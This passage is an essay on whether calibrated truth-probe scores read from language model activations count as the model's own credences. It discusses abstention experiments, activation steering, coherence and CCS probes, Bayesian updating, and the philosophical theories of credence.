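To find out whether the size of the number is right, we need choices for which the size matters. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its confidence in its best answer is p, the expected number of points for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

The expected score from answering is positive when p is above 0.75, so a model that maximizes its expected score will answer when its confidence is above 0.75 and abstain when it is below. If a wrong answer loses L points, the break-even confidence is L/(1 + L).

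Suppose the model switches from abstaining to answering at a probe score of 0.6. The model may be 75% confident at that score, in which case it isn't using the probe's scale. Or the score may be the model's confidence, but the model's values differ from the stated payoffs. If it treats the loss of 3 points as a loss of 1.5, its break-even point is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

Varying the payoffs helps to separate these possibilities. The table gives the probe score at which the model would switch under three hypotheses. In the last column, the probe is too cautious, so its scores are closer to 0.5 than the model's confidence is. (The model's log-odds are 2.7 times the probe's.)

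| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score is the model's confidence, stated payoffs | Score is the model's confidence, losses count half | Probe too cautious, stated payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

With a loss of 3 points, halved losses and a cautious probe both produce a switch at 0.60. Testing losses of 1 and 9 points distinguishes the two explanations.

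This test doesn't work for every difference in scale. Suppose the model's odds are always twice the probe's. The model then switches at probe scores of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.82, exactly as it would if it gave losses half their weight. Recalibrating a probe for a different base rate also multiplies its odds by a constant. So varying the penalty can't distinguish a model with unusual values from a probe calibrated on the wrong population.

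Researchers could separately check how the model values points by offering it gambles with the odds stated in the prompt. If the model accepts a gamble with the same payoffs only when the stated chance of success is above 75%, it is probably taking the points at face value, and any remaining discrepancy is in the probe's scale. This assumes that the model treats a stated 75% chance the same way as its own 75% confidence.

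Once the values are settled, the model's choices could give a reason to prefer one calibrated score over another, which calibration alone can't. In an earlier example, the same activations had calibrated scores of 0.94, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.17 at four base rates. If the model switches between answering and abstaining on such statements when the penalty is 4 points, its break-even confidence is 0.8, which favours the probe calibrated on the population in which half the statements are true.

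A fit between scores and choices could still be a coincidence, just as thermometers in Agadir and Casablanca can match without either affecting the other. Steering can test whether the model uses the quantity the probe reads. Suppose a statement has a probe score of 0.6 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so the model should abstain. Raising the probe's log-odds by 0.69 doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3 and brings the score to 0.75. If the model acts on the number the probe reads, it should now be indifferent between answering and abstaining. A larger or smaller effect would count against the probe's scale, even if the effect was in the right direction.

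### Abstention in four language models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models abstain from answering. They converted 1,000 difficult factual questions to a four-option multiple-choice format, gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, and prompted the models to answer with a single number. The experiment had four phases.

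In the first phase, the models couldn't abstain. The researchers mainly measured confidence by the probability a model gave its chosen option, which they recalibrated using 1,000 other questions. This measure comes from the model's output rather than a probe, but it raises the same question about scale. The models also separately rated their answers on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

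In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy was 69.1% on those it answered, compared with 63.7% on all questions in the first phase. Its confidence in the first phase was the best predictor of whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia, or any feature of the wording. The researchers estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. This implicit threshold was 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

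The third phase used activation steering on Gemma. From trials that Gemma had answered correctly, the researchers chose 25 in which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 in which it preferred it only slightly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's, then added the resulting vector to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering. With the strongest steering, it abstained on 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

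The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through each possible route. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that connects confidence with abstention.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident, and the researchers varied this threshold from 0% to 100%. They summarized each model's behaviour with a line:

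threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain = shift + scale × confidence

If a model follows the instruction exactly and the researchers' measure is its confidence, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. A model that is 80% confident should then switch when the instructed threshold reaches 80%.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Switching threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
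| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

All four models abstained more when the instructed threshold was higher and when their confidence in the first phase was lower. This is good evidence that the confidence measure ranks answers in roughly the order that matters for abstention. The researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option, so the measure can't simply reflect a decision to abstain.

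### Whether the numbers fit the choices

The 77% threshold for how confident GPT-4o needs to be before it answers is on a scale that the researchers fitted to an answer key. They divided each model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and chose the constant that made the probabilities best match the model's accuracy. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, which was extremely overconfident without the correction. If the other three options are equally likely, a recalibrated confidence of 0.77 for GPT-4o corresponds to an original probability of about 0.9998.

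The 77% therefore means roughly that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain on the kind of question it gets right 77% of the time. It could have been much more or much less than 77% sure of those answers. The estimate also depends on the statistical model, since the published coefficients of a regression on confidence alone put GPT-4o's switching point at about 56%.

Kumaran and colleagues found that recalibrated probabilities predicted abstention better than the original ones, and suggest that recalibration brings the measure closer to the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that recalibration spreads out an overconfident model's probabilities, which are crowded near 1. The regressions assume that a given difference in probability always has the same effect on the log-odds of abstaining, so spreading the probabilities out would help whatever scale the model uses.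 The advantage remained after the researchers standardized both measures, but standardizing doesn't remove the crowding.

The instructed thresholds in the fourth phase test scale more directly, and three of the four models clearly fail. DeepSeek seems to pass, with a scale of 1.05 and a small shift, if every question is assumed to be as hard as possible. This assumption is implicit in the table's switching thresholds, which leave out the regression's term for how easy a question is. For a question of average difficulty, though, DeepSeek's published coefficients give a switching threshold of about 96% at a confidence of 80%.

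There are two ways to read the line for GPT-4o. The model might be 80% confident when the measure is 80%, but so averse to errors that it abstains even when the instructed threshold is only 50%. The researchers favour this kind of explanation. Or the line might convert the researchers' scale into GPT-4o's, so that a measured 80% is a confidence of 46%. The experiment doesn't resolve this ambiguity between values and scale, which also arose in the payoff example.

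GPT-4o also switched from answering to abstaining very gradually. At a measured confidence of 80%, its fitted probability of abstaining rose from 20% at an instructed threshold of 3% to 80% at a threshold of 89%. A model that used a precise number precisely would switch much more sharply, although noise in the researchers' measure of confidence could also make the switch look gradual.

How often Gemma abstained also depended on the prompt. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the instructed threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The questions and options were the same under every wording, so Gemma's confidence in its answers probably changed much less than its willingness to abstain. Its scale of 0.66 therefore describes the model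 with only the chosen prompt.

### What the steering changed

The swing from 66.5% to 7.0% shows that the steering vector strongly affects abstention, and because adding and subtracting it have opposite effects, it is unlikely to work by damaging the model generally. But the vector may not represent confidence. The researchers selected the two groups of trials by the gap between the best answer's probability and the abstain option's. In the high-confidence group, the average probabilities were 0.64 for the chosen answer and 0.12 for abstaining, and in the low-confidence group they were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed in how likely Gemma was to abstain as well as in the probability it gave its chosen answer. A vector built from this contrast could reduce abstention just by biasing Gemma against the abstain option.

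Kumaran and colleagues chose this contrast because steering usually works best when the vector comes from the setting where it will be used. A vector from the first phase, which had no abstain option, would be a cleaner test of whether confidence itself drives abstention. Another approach would be to match the two groups on the probability of abstaining.

The mediation analysis provides little evidence about whether Gemma became less sure of its answers. Most of the effect went through the change in the gap between the best answer's probability and the abstain option's probability. Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it abstained exactly when this gap was negative. Anything that makes Gemma abstain, including greater caution with no loss of confidence, has to do so by shifting the gap.

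Other results suggest that abstention depends on more than one quantity. The models' ratings of their own answers were worse than the recalibrated probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, yet adding these ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Evidently, a signal can influence a model even if it is relatively poor at indicating the truth. A probe trained to predict the truth would tend to give such a signal little weight.

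Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activations to predict whether its answers were correct. The part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures didn't account for was useless for predicting abstention (AUROC 0.51). But the activations still predicted abstention after the researchers controlled for both measures (AUROC 0.77), so they contained information relevant to Gemma's choices that the correctness probe didn't capture. The probe was weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.59 for correctness, and a better one might capture more of it. Still, the result fits a case in which the model's readout g(h) differs from the probe's s(h).

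If a future probe passed all of these tests, its scores would fit the model's choices at every penalty, the model's values would match the stated payoffs, and steering the score would move the switching point by the predicted amount. It would then be hard to deny that the model acts on the number the probe reads. But these tests cover only one statement at a time. The model could act as if it were 80% sure that Agadir is in Morocco on one question, and 80% sure that it is in Algeria on another. Each number would fit the choices based on it, although no consistent set of probabilities could include both.

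## Do coherence and updating show that the numbers belong to the model?

Probabilism is the view that credences should obey the laws of probability. Credences of 0.8 in each of two incompatible claims break those laws, because they add up to 1.6 and the total can be at most 1. Credences should also change in the right way when evidence arrives. An observer's estimates should meet both standards too, so even if probe scores meet them, we can't conclude that the scores are the model's credences.

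### The coherence criterion

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief-like representations, including use and coherence. For degrees of belief, coherence means obeying the axioms of probability. They also require the same score for different wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". And the representation must be rich, so that a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" also works when "and" joins the two sentences.

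They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, theories of rational belief generally require it, and a model's beliefs should roughly fit our best account of rational belief if they are to explain why the model succeeds. Second, a measurement should not depend on superficial changes in how we make it. Third, coherence lets us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" had very different scores, we wouldn't know what the model believed.

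Herrmann and Levinstein expect coherence only to a degree, since people are incoherent too and still have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two explanations for incoherence, irrationality and arationality. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because the norm doesn't apply to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no reason to be coherent, because it learns from text that contains contradictions, while people learn from a world that doesn't. They think training a model to be truthful can make the norm apply to it. Incoherent scores could therefore come from a model with inconsistent beliefs or from one with no beliefs.

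### Calibrated scores that don't add up

The probe can also cause incoherent scores. Suppose a probe gives "Agadir is in Morocco" a score of 0.7 and "Agadir is not in Morocco" a score of 0.5. These scores add up to 1.2 rather than 1, but both can be perfectly calibrated. The table shows how, using invented results for a statement and its negation about each of 200 cities.

| Cities | Score, statement | Share true, statement | Score, negation | Share true, negation |
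|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 like Agadir | 0.7 | 70% | 0.5 | 30% |
| 100 others | 0.3 | 30% | 0.5 | 70% |

All 200 negations score 0.5, and 100 of them are true. The probe can distinguish the two groups of cities using the activations for the plain statements, but not using those for the negations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1 only if they are based on the same evidence, and here the evidence differs. Similarly, if only one of two forecasters has seen the radar, that forecaster's probability of rain and the other's probability of no rain needn't add up to 1.

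The observer can make the scores coherent herself. If she averages 0.7 with 1 − 0.5, she gets 0.6 for the statement, which leaves 0.4 for the negation. This works for any two scores, and she doesn't need to look at the model again, so she would get 0.6 from these scores whether the model was certain about Agadir or had no opinion.

This correction even makes the scores more accurate in one sense. Hess and Levine present a theorem by Predd and colleagues that covers any proper scoring rule. If a set of forecasts is incoherent, the nearest coherent set, with distance measured in a way that matches the rule, gets a lower total penalty whatever turns out to be true. For squared error, averaging gives the nearest coherent set here:

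| | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.5 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agadir is in Morocco | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Agadir is not in Morocco | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The observer gains 0.02 either way without learning anything about Agadir or the model. She also loses calibration, because 70% of the statements now scored 0.6 are true. If she used both sets of activations, she would get 0.7 and 0.3, which are coherent and calibrated but still her estimates.

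A model can do this kind of arithmetic too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes two tests in which a model gives probabilities for related future events, either in separate chats or in one chat. In the single-chat test, a model that has already written "70%" for an event can subtract it from 100% to get the probability that the event won't happen. Consistency across separate chats would therefore be better evidence that the answers come from a single set of probabilities.

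### Training a probe to be consistent

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe using coherence rather than truth labels. The probe therefore can't simply learn its numbers from an outside source of facts, such as an atlas. This seems to answer the main objection to reading probe scores as the model's credences.

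Researchers start with a question such as "Is Agadir in Morocco?" and make two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They record the model's activations for both and rescale them so that the probe can't easily use the final word alone. They then train a logistic probe to minimize the average of

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

where p₁ is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p₂ is its output for the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. To get a final score, researchers average p₁ with 1 − p₂, as the observer did above. The training doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false, so they have to decide that separately.

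Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this penalty is not a strictly proper scoring rule. In their summary of the argument, *still no lie detector for llms*, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16, but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001, whatever the model's credence was. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, so at best they show what the model believes, not how strongly. A strictly proper scoring rule would fix this, but it requires truth labels, so researchers who use one to get graded scores are again estimating how often statements are true.

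Even a probe's choice between true and false may be unrelated to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible penalty by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, it could track whether the city in the question has an even number of letters in its name. "Agadir" has six, so the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. "Cairo" has five, so it outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the penalty is zero. A second theorem shows that for any probe that hasn't reached the minimum, there is another with the same penalty that sorts the questions in any way we like.

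The theorems show that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that a logistic probe can compute them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, which involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead, some of them perfectly. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so a consistent probe had to respond to the combination of that word and the proposed answer.

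In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Coherence alone therefore can't show that the scores are the model's own probabilities, because a character's opinions can be just as coherent as the model's.

Simple clustering methods with no consistency term had similar successes and failures, which suggests that consistency contributed little to the results. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), most methods of this kind find the most salient feature rather than the one the prompt indicates. CCS can also fail without any planted distraction. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations, the probes had low penalties but were only 50% to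 57% accurate. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because researchers choose the better direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS probes trained from 30 random starting points on nine datasets didn't reliably reach good solutions.

Hess and Levine suggest requiring more coherence, with several probes and many related claims. This would exclude some false candidates, such as the number of letters in a city's name. But Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even all the axioms wouldn't single out truth. For example, the probability that a claim is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. A probe that follows what is true according to a consistent novel could also satisfy the axioms.

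### Where Bayes' rule is applied

Perhaps a model's response to evidence is more revealing. Suppose a probe gives "Agadir is in Morocco" a score of 0.5, and a traveller's report of Moroccan flags in the city is four times as likely if Agadir is in Morocco as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the report should raise the probability to 0.8.

An observer can calculate this without the model processing the report. To test whether the model does the updating, researchers would have to put the report in the prompt and run the statement again. The weights of the model and the probe would stay the same, but the activations would change, and the score should rise to 0.8. Herrmann and Levinstein count learning from a prompt as one way a model's beliefs could change, but leave open whether such changes must follow any rule.

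Even if the score rose to exactly 0.8, the probe could have done the updating. A logistic probe works in log-odds, so it can apply Bayes' theorem by adding. If the model stored the plausibility of the claim in one activation and the strength of the report in another, the probe might combine them when the model had not, and the model's later layers might ignore the report.

A better test would train the probe only on statements without evidence and then add the report, so that the probe could not learn from labels how strongly such reports support a statement. If the score still rose by the right amount, the model probably combined the report with what it already stored about Agadir. Researchers would also need to estimate the strength of the report from the model, because the factor of 4 is the observer's estimate, and a model that treats travellers as unreliable should update less.

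*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' updates with those expected from the theorem. The models came from five families and had been trained only to predict text. Larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. This is some evidence that the updating happens in the models, though it doesn't show that a truth probe measures the quantity they update.

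A model's probabilities shouldn't rise or fall on average when it gets no new evidence. Suppose a model gives "Morocco" a probability of 0.8 as the answer to a question about Agadir. If it generates "Morocco", the probability rises to 0.9 the next time it answers, and if it generates another country, the probability falls to 0.4. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the same as before. If the probability rose to 0.95 instead of 0.9, the average would be 0.84, so processing its own answers would have raised the model's probability on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies this kind of consistency. Researchers can check it without knowing the right answer, so a good result can't come from truth labels, as a probe's calibration can.

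### Evidence that should and shouldn't matter

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions together with different kinds of evidence. The table shows GPT-3.5's average stated confidence and how often its answers were correct.

| Evidence in the prompt | Confidence, science | Accuracy, science | Confidence, arithmetic | Accuracy, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
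| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Correct explanation | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Misleading explanation | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Explanation for another question | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

Correct explanations raised confidence, as they should. Irrelevant explanations should have left it unchanged, but they lowered it by 14 points on the science questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models followed Bayesian principles when the evidence was good but not consistently otherwise. For example, when an explanation based the right answer on a guess or a vague memory, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose to 0.85, but its confidence hardly changed.

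The other results less clearly violate Bayes' rule, which concerns the probability of one fixed claim. The table gives the model's confidence in whatever answer it chose, and the evidence may have changed that answer. If a misleading explanation led GPT-3.5 to choose a wrong answer in arithmetic, its confidence in that answer should have gone up.

The arithmetic results also show that an observer's estimate would respond to the same evidence differently from the model's stated confidence. With misleading explanations, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 0.08 to 0.02. A probe calibrated separately for each condition would average 0.08 without evidence and 0.02 with the misleading explanations. Its scores would fall because the observer can tell from the labels that the explanations are misleading, and the model had no labels.

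### Belief stability

Dies and colleagues combine coherence and updating in a measure they call graded belief stability. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris because the two claims about Oslo conflict.

To measure stability, they count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if their three-way probe classifies it as true. They then pair each belief P with every other statement x that the probe doesn't classify as false, and apply a second probe to the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these sentences whose score for "true" stays above a threshold. Across 12 models, the typical average stability was 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions of words.

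The threshold is the lowest score for "true" among the statements classified as true. Dies and colleagues call it a "model-, domain-, and probe-specific support floor". A different probe could change the set of beliefs and the threshold even if the model stayed the same. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked beliefs similarly but put most stabilities much closer to 1. The researchers therefore advise against comparing absolute values across probes or methods.

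The conditional scores also don't directly measure updating. The labels for "Given x, P" depend only on whether x and P are true, false or neither. "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" is labeled true, although Surat's location has no bearing on Oslo's, so the probe doesn't learn from these labels how strongly one claim supports another.

Dies and colleagues tested coherence by checking whether the scores for x, P and "Given x, P" could all come from one probability distribution. At most 0.21% of pairs passed exactly, but the failures were usually small. Making the scores coherent typically took a change of 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. This near-coherence may come from the labels rather than the model. The labels are coherent, so a probe that reproduced them without error would be too, whatever the model believed. The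 second method, which joined the two statements with "and", also gave different scores when the researchers reversed their order. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion explicitly covers this failure.

A behavioural experiment gives more direct evidence about the model. The researchers matched pairs of beliefs with similar probe scores but different stabilities, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged its answer three times. The probability of its original answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was statistically clear in 11 of these, and one combination showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. So the probes' scores for pairs of statements probably carry some information about how firmly a model holds its answers that the scores for single statements don't. The experiment doesn't show that the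 model uses those scores.

### Coherence when the model uses the quantity

Coherence is more useful once researchers have shown that a model uses the quantity a probe reads. Tests of that use may show which claims the model is more confident in without determining the probabilities, because squaring every score, for example, leaves the order unchanged. Coherence can determine them because the probabilities of incompatible claims must add up to the probability that one of the claims is true.

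Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, exactly one will win, and the model treats them all as equally likely. If its credences are coherent, they must be 0.1 that any given ticket will win and 0.8 that one of tickets 1 to 8 will win. Squaring these credences gives scores of 0.01 for each ticket and 0.64 for the eight together, which are incoherent as probabilities because the eight separate scores add up to only 0.08.

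The tickets can then be used to measure the model's credence. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that we can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if one is true and a dollar if the other is. Researchers could offer a model the same choice with points. If it chooses a point for Agadir being in Morocco over a point for tickets 1 to 7, but chooses tickets 1 to 9 over Agadir, its credence that Agadir is in Morocco is between 0.7 and 0.9. That would favour a probe score of 0.8 over the 0.5 from a probe calibrated at a lower base rate. Both options have the same prize, so an unusual aversion to losing points wouldn't distort the result, as it could when the model chose between answering and abstaining.

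This method assumes that the model cares about the points, though Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money. It also assumes that the model's credences are at least roughly coherent. If the model would rather bet on Morocco than on tickets 1 to 7, and would also rather bet on Algeria than on those tickets, the method can't measure its credence in either.

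## Does the answer depend on what a credence is?

The lottery method can't measure the confidence of a model that bets too much on both Morocco and Algeria. The model may have a credence about Agadir that its bets don't reflect, or it may have no such credence. Philosophers would disagree about this case because they disagree about what a credence is. Some regard it as an inner state that causes behaviour, some as a number derived from choices, and others as part of the best overall interpretation of a person or system. A calibrated score can differ from the model's credence on all of these views, but the views imply different standards for showing that the two match.

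### An inner state that causes behaviour

Realists regard credences as mental states that, together with desires, cause a person's actions. On this view, a model that is 80% sure that Agadir is in Morocco has some internal state that makes it 80% sure, whether or not anyone has found that state. A probe score is an attempt to measure that state, and it can be right or wrong. A realist could believe that the model with the strange bets is 60% sure about Morocco and that something else distorts its choices.

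In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally, in this realist sense. They also consider two other readings of a statement that a model is 75% confident. It might mean only that the model gives some next word a probability of 75%, although researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about films or the validity of arguments, which aren't claims about the next word. Or it might mean that people can get a useful, calibrated number out of the model, whatever its state of mind.

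This second reading would make the number much like an observer's estimate. Keeling and Street reject it because researchers typically say they want honest models, which report their own confidence accurately. Some researchers also warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model can be calibrated without reporting its own confidence. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, and someone who trains a probe only to catch errors may intend just the second reading. Papers that describe a probe as extracting the model's internal confidence are harder to read that way.

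Even if the claim that a model has credences is meant literally, it can be false. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The most promising argument they discuss is that credences would explain some of what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about what is where. But it might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

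Truth probes give this argument only limited support. Their success shows that activations contain information about truth, which is some reason to think that models have attitudes towards claims. As Keeling and Street point out, these attitudes need not be beliefs, because a probe would also succeed if a model had desires whose strength correlated with truth. Suppose training has given a model a stronger urge to affirm true sentences than false ones. A probe that measures this urge could give "Agadir is in Morocco" a calibrated score of 0.8, although the urge isn't a degree of belief. The difference would show in other tasks, because an urge to affirm the sentence, unlike a belief that it is true, gives the model no reason to suggest Moroccan airlines to a user who wants to fly to Agadir.

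Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. If a model simply believes some claims and not others, it has no internal state that corresponds to 80% confidence. A probe output of 0.8 would then reflect only how often statements with such activations are true.

Realists also disagree about what kind of state a credence is. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends the view that being 80% confident of something is having a thought about how strongly the evidence supports it. If that were true of language models, researchers would need to find out how a model represents "It is 80% probable that Agadir is in Morocco", rather than use a truth probe to look for a quantity attached to "Agadir is in Morocco".

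A well-known objection to this view involves Amy, who is waiting for a package. A mathematician has told her that it arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy knows that her evidence settles the matter, so it supports delivery to degree 0 or 1, but she can't tell which. She may reasonably be 50% confident without thinking that the evidence supports delivery to degree 0.5. Lennertz replies that she can accept a probability of 50% as a guide to action without believing it. Similarly, a language model's full activations settle whether the statement is true, but the observer can't tell which way, so it is reasonable for her to be 80% confident.

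### A number derived from choices

Behaviourists start from choices and derive credences from them. The classic method comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a prize that is worth 80 to her and a gamble that gives her a prize worth 100 if Agadir is in Morocco and nothing otherwise. Her degree of belief is then

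(value of the sure prize − value if false) / (value if true − value if false) = (80 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.8

This requires knowing how much she values the prizes. To measure that without already knowing her beliefs, Ramsey began with a claim whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. If she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind whether she gets the better one when the claim is true or when it is false, she must think the claim is as likely to be true as false. Ramsey could then use bets on that claim to measure the differences in value between prizes.

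The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result in the 1950s. He treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A bet on Morocco, for example, gives one point in every state where Agadir is in Morocco and none in the others. Savage's theorem is that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one set of credences with which the agent counts as maximizing expected utility. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The axioms include transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is that a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which they have the same outcome.

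The model that bets too much on both Morocco and Algeria has preferences that don't fit any probability function. A strict behaviourist would conclude that it has no credences about Agadir, not that it has hidden ones.

The uniqueness in Savage's theorem also depends on the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. A model with a credence of 0.8 that Agadir is in Morocco would make the same bets as one that had a credence of 0.5 but valued points four times as much if Agadir was in Morocco, because in both cases points in the Morocco states count four times as much as points in the others. So even a complete record of a model's choices determines its credence only if we assume something about its values.

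For a behaviourist, a probe score is at best evidence of a credence, just as a brain scan might be evidence of what a traveller would pay for a ticket. The payoff test, which varies the penalty for a wrong answer, comes much closer to measuring the credence. Whether the model's later layers use the quantity the probe reads matters only if it affects the model's choices.

There are good reasons to doubt that credences are only patterns of choice. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes two people in a state of nirvana, indifferent between every prospect and the status quo. They could still disagree about which of two claims is more likely. Likewise, if a language model didn't care about points, its choices would show nothing about its confidence, even if it had some.

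Offering an agent a bet can also change the confidence that the bet is meant to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that an agent's confidence in a claim may differ from her confidence, given the chance to bet, that the claim would be true if she bet on it. For instance, a model offered a high-stakes bet about Agadir might suspect a trick question, and its bet would then reflect lower confidence than it had before the offer. A probe avoids this problem because researchers can record activations without offering a bet.

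Ramsey may not have been the strictest kind of behaviourist. Lennertz suggests that he may have regarded credences as real mental states that we should understand through behaviour. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of probability in his earlier article with one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

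Keeling and Street doubt that researchers mean confidence in the behaviourist sense when they attribute it to models. Most of the evidence researchers cite isn't a pattern of consistent choices, and a number derived from choices wouldn't give them the insight into a model's processing that they hope for.

### The best interpretation of the whole system

Interpretivists, including Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, think that someone's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best sense of her as a whole. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means, and asks how the physical facts determine the rest. He answers that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are those that best fit a set of common-sense principles about people.

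Two of the principles matter most for credences. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his behaviour has the highest expected utility among his options. Under the Principle of Charity, he should believe roughly what we would have believed in his place. The fit need only be approximate, so an interpretivist could attribute credences to the model with the strange bets if those credences made good sense of nearly everything else it did.

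Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that under interpretivism, it isn't directly relevant whether a system has inner states of a particular kind. But Lewis counts the inner workings of Karl, the person being interpreted, among the physical facts, along with what would happen if they were different. An interpretivist who follows Lewis can therefore use activations and steering experiments as evidence.

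Konek proposes a version that is directly relevant to probes. In Konek's example, Grandma predicts the weather from feelings in her bones and the behaviour of cows. You open a weather app and find that its probabilities support exactly the opinions she holds, such as that rain this evening is more likely than not. If no other estimates would make better sense of her opinions, the app's probabilities count as her credences, even though she has never seen the app. Konek calls a thermometer reading an estimate without an estimator, and the numbers that make sense of Grandma's opinions can likewise be estimates that nobody has produced.

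We should therefore not deny that a score is the model's credence just because it comes from a probe. An interpretivist can go further and reject the contrast between an observer's estimate and the model's own confidence. We attribute credences to predict and explain what people do. Suppose a score of 0.8 for "Agadir is in Morocco" let us predict and explain when the model hedges, which bets it accepts and how it responds to a user who disagrees. Saying that the 0.8 was really the model's own would then seem to add nothing.

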